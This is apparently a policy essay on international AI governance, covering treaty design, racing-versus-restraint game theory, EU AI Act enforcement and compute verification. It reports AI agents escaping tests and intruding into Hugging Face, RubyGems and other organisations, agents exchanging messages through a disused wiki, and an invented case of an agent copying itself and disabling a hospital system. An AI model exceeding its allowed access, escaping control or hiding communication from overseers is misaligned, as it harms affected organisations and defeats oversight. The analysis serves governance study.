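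The promise to share alerts is more valuable. Companies can act on a warning about a flaw within hours, and they do not need a treaty to send one. The Call also includes both governments and developers, whereas the channel between Washington and Beijing is only for governments. The Call's value will depend on whether signatories send alerts that embarrass them, and one month is too short to tell.

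Britain wants to seek agreement in a larger group, the G20. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and announced that Britain would use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact". The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026).

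The G20 is a sensible choice because the United States, China, India and Brazil are all members. In Shenzhen, Xi used very similar language about human control, so China could probably accept that part easily. The independent checks resemble the third layer of the White House accord, so British diplomats could present them to Washington as an American idea. Disclosure of incidents would be harder, because none of the accord's four layers requires a company to tell anyone outside it.

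The G20 normally works by consensus, so Trump can in effect veto any text that includes the United States. The other members could adopt one without it, as they did in Johannesburg in November 2025, when they issued a declaration despite an American boycott. But the United States has most of the leading developers, and a compact without it would be similar to the Paris Call, though with more signatories.

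The complaints about missing deadlines and common limits also apply to Britain's plan, although its drafters still have time to add them. Burnham's answer is to put international principles before a dedicated British AI bill, as Business Quarter reports in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). The French could defend their Call on similar grounds, since agreement on principles gives governments something to build on and a first draft full of deadlines might have attracted fewer than six countries.

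This has some merit, since the Bletchley meeting led to new institutions as well as a declaration. But Britain does not need other countries' consent to regulate companies that sell AI to its citizens. A parliamentary committee called for an AI bill in September. Until one passes, Burnham will be asking other governments to endorse independent checks that are not compulsory in Britain.

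## How the proposals support and obstruct one another

Britain wants international principles before a national law. The EU passed its law first, and the United States and China have begun with a bilateral communication channel. The order matters because binding rules, shared information and agreement between the major powers each depend on at least one of the others.

### What each proposal needs from the others

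A law can require companies to report facts about frontier AI, as the incident-reporting rules in the EU and California do. If governments exchanged these reports and checked them, each could see whether the others were keeping their promises.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that effective checks would give countries more confidence that rivals were not exploiting their caution. Governments with that assurance could join stricter agreements and pass stricter laws, which would produce better reports.

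The process can also run in reverse, because weaker laws bring in fewer reports and so give each government more reason to assume the worst about the other. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* observed in July 2025 that American and Chinese lawmakers both seemed to be retreating from ambitious rules because neither country wanted to fall behind. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) blames talk of an arms race, which lets every major player support "responsible AI" while delaying or weakening actual constraints. California has since passed SB 53, so the fear of falling behind does not stop every law.

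At present the process fails when information has to pass between governments. When a developer files a report in California, state officials learn something from it, but the Chinese government does not see the report and could not check it if it did. A legislature can require reporting without any foreign government's consent, but it cannot create trust between rivals on its own.

### Where they conflict

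Stricter duties can deter states from joining. A government willing to report incidents may refuse to join an agreement that also requires it to admit inspectors. Heavy penalties may also discourage openness, because a company that could be fined 3% of its turnover has a reason to call an incident minor.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of a pause in AI development, cites the political scientists Coe and Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the openness it requires can threaten a country's security. For example, an inspector who confirms that a data centre is not training a forbidden model also learns how many chips it has, and perhaps how to attack it.

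American export controls on chips can also make monitoring harder. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, reports that the US Justice Department broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips in about eight months, using false shipping papers to hide their destination. The case shows that controls lead some sellers to hide their trade, but not how much trade is hidden. Washington could reasonably accept less complete records of China's chips if the controls leave China with fewer of them.

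Universal forums move slowly, and many of the governments that attend do little of the work. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) finds that only a few states take an active and continuous part in the main international efforts. A meeting of 163 delegations can make a rule more legitimate, but it cannot easily revise a reporting threshold every few months.

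### How much an agreement demands and how many join

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, define the depth of a treaty as how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. They were answering scholars who had concluded that punishment mattered little because states obey most treaties even though hardly anyone punishes violations. The paper compares this reasoning to judging school orchestras by counting their mistakes. An orchestra that seldom rehearses can make few mistakes if it picks easy pieces, and governments likewise prefer treaties they expect to keep.

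Their two-country model of a tariff agreement shows why deeper treaties need more enforcement. Either country can punish the other's cheating by suspending the agreement for a time. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5% will hold if the suspension lasts two periods. Even a permanent suspension cannot support a cut of more than about 37%, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of the treaty.

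From 1954 to 1978, governments limited the oil that tankers could discharge at sea, with little success. They then required tankers to have separate ballast tanks, which an inspector can see, and allowed ports to detain ships without the right certificate. A day's detention cost the owner about $20,000, and compliance became almost perfect. A demanding AI rule would probably also work better if it required something inspectors could see, such as a monitored data centre, and if violators lost access to a valuable market.

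Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, asks how many states will join a treaty when no outside authority can enforce it. If many countries share the problem, Barrett finds, such agreements achieve little. A report that Barrett wrote for the FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, works through an example with ten identical countries. Each pays to cut its own pollution, and all ten benefit from every cut. The net benefit to country i is

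NBᵢ = wQ − cqᵢ²/2

Here qᵢ is the country's own cut, Q is the total cut by all ten, w is the value of each unit to each country, and c determines how quickly costs rise. In the example, w is 10 and c is 0.25. Outsiders cut 40 units each, which is best for them individually. Treaty members choose the cut that is best for the members as a group, so each member cuts more whenever another country joins.

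| Countries in the treaty | Cut by each member | Net benefit to each member | Net benefit to each outsider | Total for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 3,800 | 38,000 |
| 2 | 80 | 4,000 | 4,600 | 44,800 |
| 3 | 120 | 4,600 | 6,200 | 57,200 |
| 4 | 160 | 5,600 | 8,600 | 74,000 |
| 10 | 400 | 20,000 | – | 200,000 |

When the treaty has three members, a country outside it gets 6,200 but would get only 5,600 as the fourth member, so it stays out. The treaty stops at three countries and achieves about 12% of the gain available from full cooperation.

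Small groups of countries can do better. FAO's *International environmental agreements reconsidered*, the last chapter of Barrett's report, describes a 1911 treaty that protected fur seals in the North Pacific. Its parties were the United States, Russia, Japan, and Britain on behalf of Canada. They banned hunting at sea, and Russia and the United States compensated Canada and Japan with a share of the pelts. If the parties could not settle a violation, any of them could end the treaty, which would have hurt them all.

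The Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, appears to contradict the theory because nearly every country has joined it. Barrett answers that the treaty may not have changed behaviour much. A 1988 American government study estimated that the United States would gain about $1.4 trillion, at a cost of $21 billion, by carrying out its obligations even if no other country did, so it hardly needed a treaty to persuade it to act.

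Frontier AI development resembles the seal hunt more than ozone depletion, because two countries do most of it. But the theory fits AI imperfectly. The Council of Europe's convention demands fairly little of companies and still has only one ratification, so an undemanding treaty does not automatically attract members. Downs and colleagues themselves leave open whether states must choose between an ambitious agreement and a large membership. The choice also arises only for agreements, and the EU's law makes heavy demands of American developers without needing American consent.

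### A game with two states

Fear of a rival is easier to see in a two-player game. Suppose states A and B can each either restrain their AI development or race. The payoffs below are illustrative, with A's listed first.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If state B restrains, state A gets 3 by restraining and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by restraining and 1 by racing. The same payoffs apply to B, so each state does better by racing whatever the other does. Both therefore race and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by restraining. Trust does not solve this prisoner's dilemma, because each state would gain by cheating even if it were certain that the other would not.

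The two states need enforcement. Suppose B catches A cheating in time with probability q and responds by racing too, which leaves A with 1 instead of 4. On average, cheating is then worth

4(1 − q) + 1q = 4 − 3q

Restraint is worth 3, so cheating is no better than restraint once q reaches one third. Imperfect monitoring can therefore work as long as it is quick enough and the threat is believable. The threat is believable in this game because B gets 1 by responding and 0 by doing nothing.

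Suppose both governments come to think that racing alone is dangerous, perhaps because a hurried developer could lose control of its system. The lone racer's payoff then falls from 4 to 2.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

A now does best to restrain if B restrains, but still does best to race if B races. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only if none of them leaves to chase a hare. Each state mainly needs assurance that the other will restrain. If A thinks B will restrain with probability p, restraint is worth 3p to A and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, so A should restrain if p is above one half. Inspections, shared test results or a record of honest incident reports could raise p without threats.

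Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that the real situation is closer to the second game than many people in Washington believe. They reduce the lone racer's payoff from 4 to 3 because the winner of a race might not stay dominant. A rival could, for instance, steal its model or sabotage its data centre. But at 3, racing alone is worth the same as joint restraint, and a state with any doubt about its rival would still do better to race. They add that a state which holds back makes its rival less likely to race, an effect the payoffs leave out.

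*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) is more pessimistic, arguing that companies and states have a strong incentive to break any agreement because they can train AI models in secret and no global authority can enforce one. It also acknowledges that the results of modelling such incentives depend on the numbers used.

Both governments have to believe that racing alone is dangerous. If only the United States did, China would still race, and the United States, expecting this, would race too. Trump and Chinese state-backed media have each dismissed warnings of catastrophe as a way to help the other country, so it would be rash to assume that either government sees racing alone as dangerous. Scientific assessments could help if both countries accepted their findings on loss of control.

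### How long a lead lasts

The payoffs depend partly on how quickly a rival can catch up. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long ago a public closed model had first matched the score of the best open-weight model. On 3 December, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and it was 93 days behind. It had been 64 days behind when Moonshot published the weights a month earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

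Other measures give longer gaps. Epoch AI puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months. *How far behind are open models?*, an undated analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones, perhaps because developers can prepare for tests they have seen.

None of these figures measures the gap in AI capability between the two countries. Raschka points out that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the American lead could be longer than three months. Chinese companies may also have better models that they have not released.

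A short lead over a rival reduces what a state can gain by racing alone, because the rival will soon have something similar. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that an agreement is most stable when the first state to break it gains the least. But a short lead also leaves less time to respond to cheating.

Gan estimates how much time there would be. In the paper's main example, the follower is six months behind but needs twelve months to catch a leader that stops, because it makes most of its progress by copying the leader and has less to copy as the gap closes. In a simplified version of the model,

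catch-up time ÷ original lead = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) ÷ u

where u is the ratio of progress from copying to progress from the follower's own research when the leader stops. If copying supplies four fifths of the progress, u is 4 and catching up takes about twice as long as the original lead. A three-month lead would therefore last about six months.

Catch-up time shrinks during a pause even if neither state cheats. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, so a state that broke the agreement later would have more chips. Catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start to 8.6 after one year and 5.7 after two. The states then need more intensive monitoring to deter cheating, and eventually the monitoring costs more than they gain from cooperating. In the example, this happens when catch-up time falls below 6.9 months, almost 19 months into the pause. Halving the cost of monitoring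 would extend this limit to about 32 months, and doubling it would rule out the agreement from the start.

With these numbers, a three-month lead would be too short to support a pause. Gan chose the payoffs for illustration, so this result is a reason for concern, not a forecast. Gan also assumes that a temporary lead is valuable in itself. In the main example, a cheating follower overtakes the paused leader, but the leader still reaches the most advanced level first once it restarts. However, the model includes the resources spent on monitoring but not the security risk of revealing secrets, which would make an agreement harder to sustain.

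### One incident under four systems

An invented case shows how little of the necessary information would reach a rival government today. In February 2027, an AI agent escapes from a security test at a large Californian company. The model behind it took more than 10^26 operations to train and is already on sale in Europe. The agent copies itself to rented servers and shuts down the records system of a hospital in Lisbon, where a patient suffers a serious injury as a result. It also tries and fails to enter the network of a power company in Guangdong.

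Under EU law, the company must report the incident to the Commission's AI Office. The Office could warn other governments, but the law does not require the company to report to the US or Chinese government.

The company must also report to California, within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger, and to New York within 72 hours. State officials can pass the reports on to the federal government. Federal officials would have to contact China, but the company has no general duty to report to them.

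Once they know, they may use the US–China channel. The published texts do not specify whether a failed intrusion counts as an incident. Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel* reports that, before the September summit, officials had discussed early warnings of potential threats. That wording would cover the attempt in Guangdong more clearly. The power company's engineers may already have traced the attack to an American server. If they have, Beijing could be considering its response before Washington has heard of the escape.

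Any government may raise the case at the next UN Dialogue, which might help others learn from the failure. But the Dialogue could be months away and cannot help anyone contain the failure.

| System | Who has a duty to report, and to whom | Who may pass it on | Where the information may stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The company, to the AI Office | The AI Office | Brussels |
| California and New York laws | The company, to each state | State officials | The two state governments |
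| US–China channel | Nobody, under the published terms | The American government | Washington or Beijing |
| UN Dialogue | Nobody | Any government | With governments that choose not to raise it |

The reporting duties depend on details that have little to do with the danger. If the model had fallen below the American states' compute thresholds and the company had kept it off the European market, none of these laws would clearly have required a report.

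### Which should come first

Starting with law makes the most sense for reporting duties, because a legislature can impose them at once and they slow developers very little. It makes less sense for limits on development, because a country that restrains only its own companies puts itself at a disadvantage while its rivals continue. Lawmakers who fear this may weaken the limits until they have little effect.

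Governments that start by sharing information can raise confidence before asking anyone to give something up. This suits the second game, but in the first game facts alone do not deter a state that would gain by cheating, so someone must also be ready to respond. Under voluntary schemes, companies that readily describe their safety practices may still refuse to disclose anything that would make them lose their lead.

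An agreement between the United States and China would cover most frontier AI development, and Barrett's work gives some reason to think that two countries can achieve more together than a hundred can. But neither government can reliably promise that its companies will do something it has no power to require, and each will doubt promises from the other that it cannot check. Other countries may resist terms they had no part in writing.

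Governments can pursue some of these proposals at the same time. The United States could pass an incident-reporting law while its officials negotiate a threshold with China, and each step would make the other more useful. The order matters much more for limits on development, where a mistake could cause a country to lose its lead or leave a dangerous project unchecked.

That choice depends on two factual questions. The first is whether binding rules change what developers do, including developers based abroad. If they do, governments can achieve more through their own laws before the major powers agree. The second is whether inspectors can check reports about AI development without exposing secrets. If they cannot, the United States and China are unlikely to accept any limit that either would gain by breaking.

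## Do binding rules change what developers do, including those based elsewhere?

Governments have far more experience with treaties than with AI laws, and the record of treaties is discouraging. In 2022 Steven Hoffman and colleagues published *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Hoffman writes for Democracy Without Borders that the work took ten years, during which the team searched 11 databases and went through 24,096 records to find 224 studies that quantified treaties' effects. The team then pooled the results of the 82 better-quality studies.

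Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects, but treaties on other subjects, such as the environment and human rights, mostly did not. Enforcement was the only feature within negotiators' control that seemed likely to improve these other treaties, and Poirier and Hoffman recommend it to policymakers in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*. The team's research plan, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, counts public naming and shaming as enforcement, along with fines and legal penalties, so the result does not specifically support heavy fines.

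It is hard to tell from such studies what a treaty caused, because governments choose which treaties to join. If only governments that already treat prisoners well sign a treaty against torture, members will look better than non-members even if the treaty changed nothing. If governments instead join because they have a serious problem, a useful treaty can look like a failure. The finding on enforcement has a similar weakness. Trade negotiators may accept strong enforcement because they want the deal to work. Their shared interest would then explain both the enforcement and the success.

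One published comment, *Ethical and Practical Considerations for an Agreement to Ensure Equitable Vaccine Access*, accepts the review's conclusion and uses it to question health treaties that lack enforcement. Research on environmental agreements is more mixed. *The politics of multilateral environmental agreements lessons from 20 years of INEA* reports that some scholars consider treaties more effective when they give different duties to countries with different interests, a design negotiators can also choose. Scholars also disagree about whether a treaty must solve the problem to count as effective or only change what governments do.

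### Three treaties and the countries outside them

Treaties on ozone, landmines and nuclear weapons provide some evidence, but not enough, that law can work even if the leading powers stay out. Supporters of early AI rules sometimes make this argument.

The Montreal Protocol began with 24 countries in 1987 and now includes every member of the United Nations, according to *Accounting for unintended consequences of resource policy*. The treaty put pressure on non-members by restricting trade with them. From 1990, members could not import CFCs, the main chemicals that damage the ozone layer, from non-members. Later restrictions covered exports to non-members and products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators. A non-member was exempt from these restrictions if it showed that it kept to the treaty's limits.

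China, India and South Korea stayed out of the treaty at first. South Korea, which sold electronics and cars to members, joined in 1992. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, but by then members had agreed to set up a fund for poorer countries' costs, so the trade measures do not fully explain their decisions. Taiwan is better evidence because it could not join and received nothing from the fund, yet it cut its use of CFCs in line with the treaty, largely to protect its exports. However, the United States, the largest producer of CFCs, supported the treaty. The case is therefore good evidence that members can use trade to change what outsiders do, but not that they can do so without the leading power.

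The 1997 landmine ban went ahead without the United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan, and it has no trade measures against them. Its members have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. The United States had stopped exporting anti-personnel mines in 1992, before the treaty existed. In 2014 it gave up using them outside the Korean peninsula, a policy that Trump reversed in 2020 and Biden restored in 2022. In 2024 Biden sent such mines to Ukraine, a treaty member.

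Russia has laid mines across Ukraine on a huge scale since 2022. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they were leaving the treaty banning anti-personnel mines, because they feared a Russian attack. The ban probably did make mines less acceptable, even to the US government. But it had the least influence in wartime, when armies most wanted mines, and the conduct of a powerful state outside the treaty eventually drove members out.

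The nuclear weapons ban has changed the least. In 2017, 122 governments voted for the text, and it took effect in January 2021. None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined, nor has any member of NATO. All nine still have their weapons, and outside estimates put China's arsenal at about 350 warheads in 2021 and 600 in 2025. The treaty may have influenced investors somewhat. For example, the Dutch pension fund ABP announced in January 2018 that it would sell its shares in companies that make nuclear weapons, although the Netherlands had voted against the treaty. Supporters also hope the ban will slowly make the weapons less acceptable, but frontier AI is developing too fast for governments to rely on a similar effect.

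Only the ozone treaty gave members control over something that outsiders badly wanted. The EU is in a similar position with AI developers because it controls access to a large market.

### Market access as leverage

A foreign provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market must appoint a representative there, so the Commission has somebody to deal with. Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, told The Next Web that "a US address does not put a lab outside the EU regulator's reach".

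For a company that makes a quarter of its sales in the EU, the maximum fine of 3% of worldwide turnover equals 12% of a year's European sales. The company would lose far more by leaving Europe than by paying the fine. It would therefore probably comply with any rule that cost less than the fine, but might accept the fine if compliance meant holding back its best model for months while competitors released theirs.

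Lawyers disagree about what the Commission could do if a company paid its fines and kept breaking the rules. Barry Scannell of the Irish law firm William Fry told MLex (2026) that the AI Office cannot keep a model off the European market, and that its strongest power is to impose fines. The Commission, however, lists restriction, withdrawal and recall among its powers. Both are partly right, because under the Act the Commission requests that the provider withdraw the model and can fine a provider that refuses. A company determined to stay could therefore pay the fine and keep its model on the market. Even a complete withdrawal would do little about a model whose weights are already on the internet.

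The Commission also needs staff and political support to use its powers. According to Agence Europe, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety before enforcement began. After the EU fined Google $1 billion under its digital competition law in July 2026, Trump threatened "substantial" tariffs. Anton Leicht, whose criticism Schwab and colleagues discuss, argues that enforcement against frontier developers is politically fragile and that foreign technology rules worked better when they attracted less attention. The Google fine partly answers his argument, since the Commission imposed it despite the risk of retaliation.

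The EU's rules may do less for people elsewhere than its data protection law, the GDPR, did. The GDPR led many firms to rebuild the systems that stored and processed data, which left them little reason to keep a weaker version for other countries. Christoph expects AI companies to vary only their documents, but he accepts that the EU could still influence frontier models, though only if it set its requirements early enough. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Risk without borders* adds that the Act's gaps make it a poor model for other countries to copy.

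Companies may also arrange their work to avoid the rules. In *Red Teaming AI Policy*, Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025) use the word "avoision" for conduct on the line between lawful avoidance and unlawful evasion. A firm can try to stay outside the Act, qualify for an exemption, or fall into a category with lighter duties. A frontier developer may be most tempted to keep its strongest model for internal use, if the Act does not cover models used that way.

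### What has changed since the Act

Some apparent effects of the Act began before it entered into force in August 2024. Anthropic and OpenAI published their first frameworks for managing frontier risks in 2023, and Google DeepMind published one in May 2024. That month, sixteen companies at the Seoul summit promised to publish such frameworks. The Act may have kept companies from abandoning these plans, but they did not get the idea from it. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish their frameworks.

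The code of practice is more clearly a product of the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it in 2025. Meta refused, complaining of legal uncertainty and demands that went beyond the Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The first list of signatories included no large Chinese developer. In July 2026, as enforcement approached, OpenAI set out how its safety work matched the code (Daws (2026), in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*). This is evidence that the company took the code seriously, but it could have matched its existing practices to the code without changing them.

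European law has affected products. In March 2023 Italy's privacy regulator blocked ChatGPT, and OpenAI brought it back four weeks later with an age check and a way for users to keep their data out of training. In 2024 Apple delayed its AI features in the EU because of competition rules, and Meta withheld a model that could process images, citing unpredictable regulation. These companies were responding mainly to privacy and competition law. There seems to be no equally clear public case of a developer delaying a model because of the AI Act's rules on dangerous capabilities.

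OpenAI also acted without a legal order when it made the largest known change in a developer's conduct in 2026. After its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, the company stopped developing and testing its advanced models for two weeks and tightened security, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face* (2026). It may have had regulators in mind, but it had plenty of other reasons to stop.

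Incident reports are the best evidence so far that the Act affects companies based abroad. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face incident to the AI Office. By contrast, Fischer and Presta's *AI Goes Off Script* (2026) reports that after OpenAI discovered the June intrusion into Australia's Medicare statistics service, it took a month to notify the Australian government, and did so through a general public inbox. They also find that no US federal law clearly requires such reports, and that none of the known escapes has clearly met California's definition of a critical safety incident. European law seems to have produced a report that American law would not have required. The comparison is imperfect, because Hugging Face had itself made the breach public and OpenAI had less to lose by reporting it.

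### The first large test

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, announced on 16 July 2026 that an autonomous agent had attacked its systems. Five days later OpenAI said its own agents were responsible. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful, unreleased model (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*). Anthropic then disclosed that a Claude model had entered the systems of three outside organisations during tests. OpenAI published a technical report and let METR investigate, and Anthropic published its own assessment.

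By 31 July the Commission was in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic (Foo, in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). It gained its enforcement powers two days later, and by early September it had sent requests for information to more than 30 AI companies. That month Google said that a Gemini model had also accessed the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test. Britain's AI Security Institute also recorded nineteen unsanctioned actions by agents against real systems or people in ten evaluation runs (cited by Schwab and colleagues).

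The European Commission says its scientific panel held a special meeting on 9 October about models escaping human control. On 14 October the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said the AI Office had begun enforcing the rules. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that the Office's questions covered security, including whether companies run models in environments the models cannot leave. OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over some documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient.

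On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. In the latest report, published two days later, a Commission spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission had therefore not yet announced formal proceedings or accused either company of breaking the law. In formal proceedings, it would give a company its preliminary findings and let it respond before deciding on a fine, under an EU regulation that took effect on 10 August (reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*).

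OpenAI's record of reporting other incidents is mixed. In September a Commission spokesperson confirmed that the company had not reported its agents' activity in May on RubyGems, an online software registry (Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). Outside researchers had revealed the incident and alleged that the agents had looked for a security flaw to exploit. OpenAI replied that the agents had done harmless tasks and retrieved public information, and that it could not confirm the allegation.

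News outlets disagree about whether OpenAI reported a third incident, in which its agents spent two months using a disused German wiki to exchange messages. Euractiv wrote that the company did not. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* cites a Commission spokesperson who confirmed that a report had arrived, but not when. The date matters because the Act requires a report "without undue delay". Again, researchers outside the company had discovered the incident, and a duty to report has no effect until someone at the developer notices what happened.

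### Whether the exemption for testing applies

The companies' main legal defence could be Article 2(8) of the Act. As quoted by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, it exempts "any research, testing or development activity regarding AI systems or AI models" before a provider places them on the market or puts them into service. Recital 25 explains that the Act should not undermine research and development (text hosted by the Future of Life Institute). The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. Its drafters apparently did not consider a laboratory test that reached the real world by accident.

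Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported opposing views on whether the Act applies when a model escapes during testing, which Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) summarises. Scannell said that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity", and that it was a stretch to treat an escape as putting an agent into service. A Commission official agreed that the AI Office would not enforce the law during testing, but argued that the Act applies once a model escapes and affects the EU market. The official compared this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

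The comparison is a good reason to have such a law, but a weak basis for interpreting the current Act that way. The exemption depends on whether the provider has placed the model on the market, not on where the damage occurs. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that the Act is product legislation and that applying it to unreleased models raises complex questions (*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, 2026).

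The Commission also told MLex that a company's internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market. If a court accepted this, companies could no longer avoid the Act by keeping a model internal. The Commission told Soares that the duties to assess and reduce systemic risks apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", beginning with its main training run. This is hard to reconcile with the official's promise not to enforce during testing, unless the early duties bind only providers that later release the model.

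The Commission may have a stronger case if it limits its argument to GPT-5.6 Sol. If that model was already on the European market when its agents attacked Hugging Face, the exemption for models not yet released should not cover it. The Commission could then ask whether OpenAI had properly assessed the model's risks, without first proving that the Act covers unreleased models. OpenAI could reply, as it has already said, that the unreleased model was mainly responsible. The answer may differ for Anthropic, depending on which model it was testing and whether that model was on sale in Europe.

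Lawyers also disagree about what counts as a serious incident. The Act's definition covers death, injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights and serious harm to property or the environment. The Hugging Face attack may have caused none of these. The Commission's guidance includes cybersecurity breaches but is not binding. Herbosch and Bastians (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, published in Lawfare, that OpenAI had to report the attack but that companies may not have to report future incidents.

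Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, told MLex that the Commission's plan to judge each case separately was "not enough for legal certainty". He said the EU would need to amend the law if the exemption turned out to cover escapes. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute replied that nobody should read the Act as creating a "regulatory black hole" for experimental agents that leave the laboratory. Uuk's position is attractive as policy, but Lagodinsky's is safer because a court may decide that the drafters left such a gap by mistake.

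### What would settle the question

For the Act to work, the Commission needs to change how developers test and use their models, including in American laboratories. A fine alone would not show this, since a company could pay it and change nothing. A simple check is to compare how developers respond to requests for model access before and after the Commission can compel them. The Commission did not yet have that power in June 2026, when Anthropic agreed to give the EU access to its powerful Mythos model after months of requests.

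| What to watch | Evidence that the law works | Evidence that it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Access to models | Developers give the AI Office access within weeks of a request | Requests still take months, or developers offer only weaker models |
| Incident reports | Developers report escapes before outsiders find them | Researchers and journalists keep finding unreported escapes |
| Formal investigations | The Commission requires specific safeguards, and outside evaluators find them in use at the companies' American sites | The cases end in general promises, or in fines with no change in testing |
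| The testing exemption | A court holds that the Act covers escapes, or the EU amends it to do so | Developers avoid the Act by keeping their strongest models for internal use |
| Users outside Europe | Developers adopt the same safeguards everywhere | Developers make only a safer European version, or only European paperwork |

The results may take a while. The Commission opened its first investigations of Apple and Meta under its digital competition law in March 2024 and fined both thirteen months later. At that pace, an AI investigation opened in December 2026 would end in early 2028, and an appeal could add years. Developers will have replaced the models under investigation several times by then. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin told Soares that a provider can simply say it has shut down a model and moved to another. The Commission would therefore do better to require changes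 in how a company runs its tests, because those changes would also apply to later models.

Even if developers do improve, pressure from others may be part of the reason. The US Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency, has also demanded documents about safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic, and a non-profit is suing OpenAI under California's computer crime law. The clearest evidence of the EU's influence would be a safeguard that only European law requires but an American developer also uses in the United States.

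## Can reports about AI development be checked without exposing secrets?

EU law lets the European Commission demand documents from OpenAI, which has to trust EU officials to keep them confidential. The United States and China have no such law between them and little trust in each other. Each would want proof that the other's reports about AI development were true, but neither would hand over model weights, training methods or anything from a military laboratory to prove its own.

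Suppose the United States and China agreed that developers must test any model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP for its ability to help people make biological weapons. A Chinese inspector would have to confirm that an American company had declared every such model, and that the model it tested was the one it later released. The simplest way would be to copy the weights and repeat the test in Beijing, but that would give China the model.

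*Verifying International Agreements on AI* divides the inspector's task into four questions:

- Did the developer really do the training or other computing that it declared?
- Did that work comply with the rules?
- Did any known data centre do a large computing job that nobody declared?
- Does anyone have a large data centre that nobody declared?

The system is only about as strong as its weakest check, because a government that wanted to cheat would exploit that one. The paper deals only with computing on the scale of thousands of chips running for months, and leaves open which rules are worth checking.

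### What a large training run looks like from outside

Take a run of 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in California and South Korea. A chip that can perform 10^15 operations per second, roughly the peak speed of an H100, might reach 40% of that in practice. With 30,000 such chips, the run takes

10^26 ÷ (30,000 × 10^15 × 0.4) ≈ 8.3 million seconds, or about 96 days

An H100 draws up to 700 watts. If its share of the servers, networking and cooling doubles that to 1.4 kilowatts, the whole cluster draws 42 megawatts, about as much as 35,000 American homes. Over 96 days it uses about 97 gigawatt-hours. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that BLOOM, a much smaller model from 2022, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day during training. The cluster would use about 280 times as much.

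A grid operator would notice a new load of that size. Satellite photographs can show the building, its cooling equipment and its electrical substation, and infrared images can show the heat it gives off. Customs data and chip makers' invoices show where many of the chips went. Together these records show roughly how much computing a site could do and when it was busy.

Power readings do not show what the computers were doing. Like AI training, climate models and drug simulations run for weeks at high power, and so does a data centre that answers customers' questions with a finished model. Ansari found no published figures on how often an observer relying on power use would mistake other work for AI training.

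Software detects AI training more accurately when it also has data on network traffic and chip activity. In cloud data centres whose operators cooperated, one set of programs recognised AI training with 95% accuracy. Even at that accuracy, many alarms can be false when few jobs are AI training. If 50 of 1,000 large jobs are AI training, and the software is right 95% of the time about both kinds, it will correctly flag about 48 training runs and wrongly flag about 48 other jobs. Half of its alarms will then be false.

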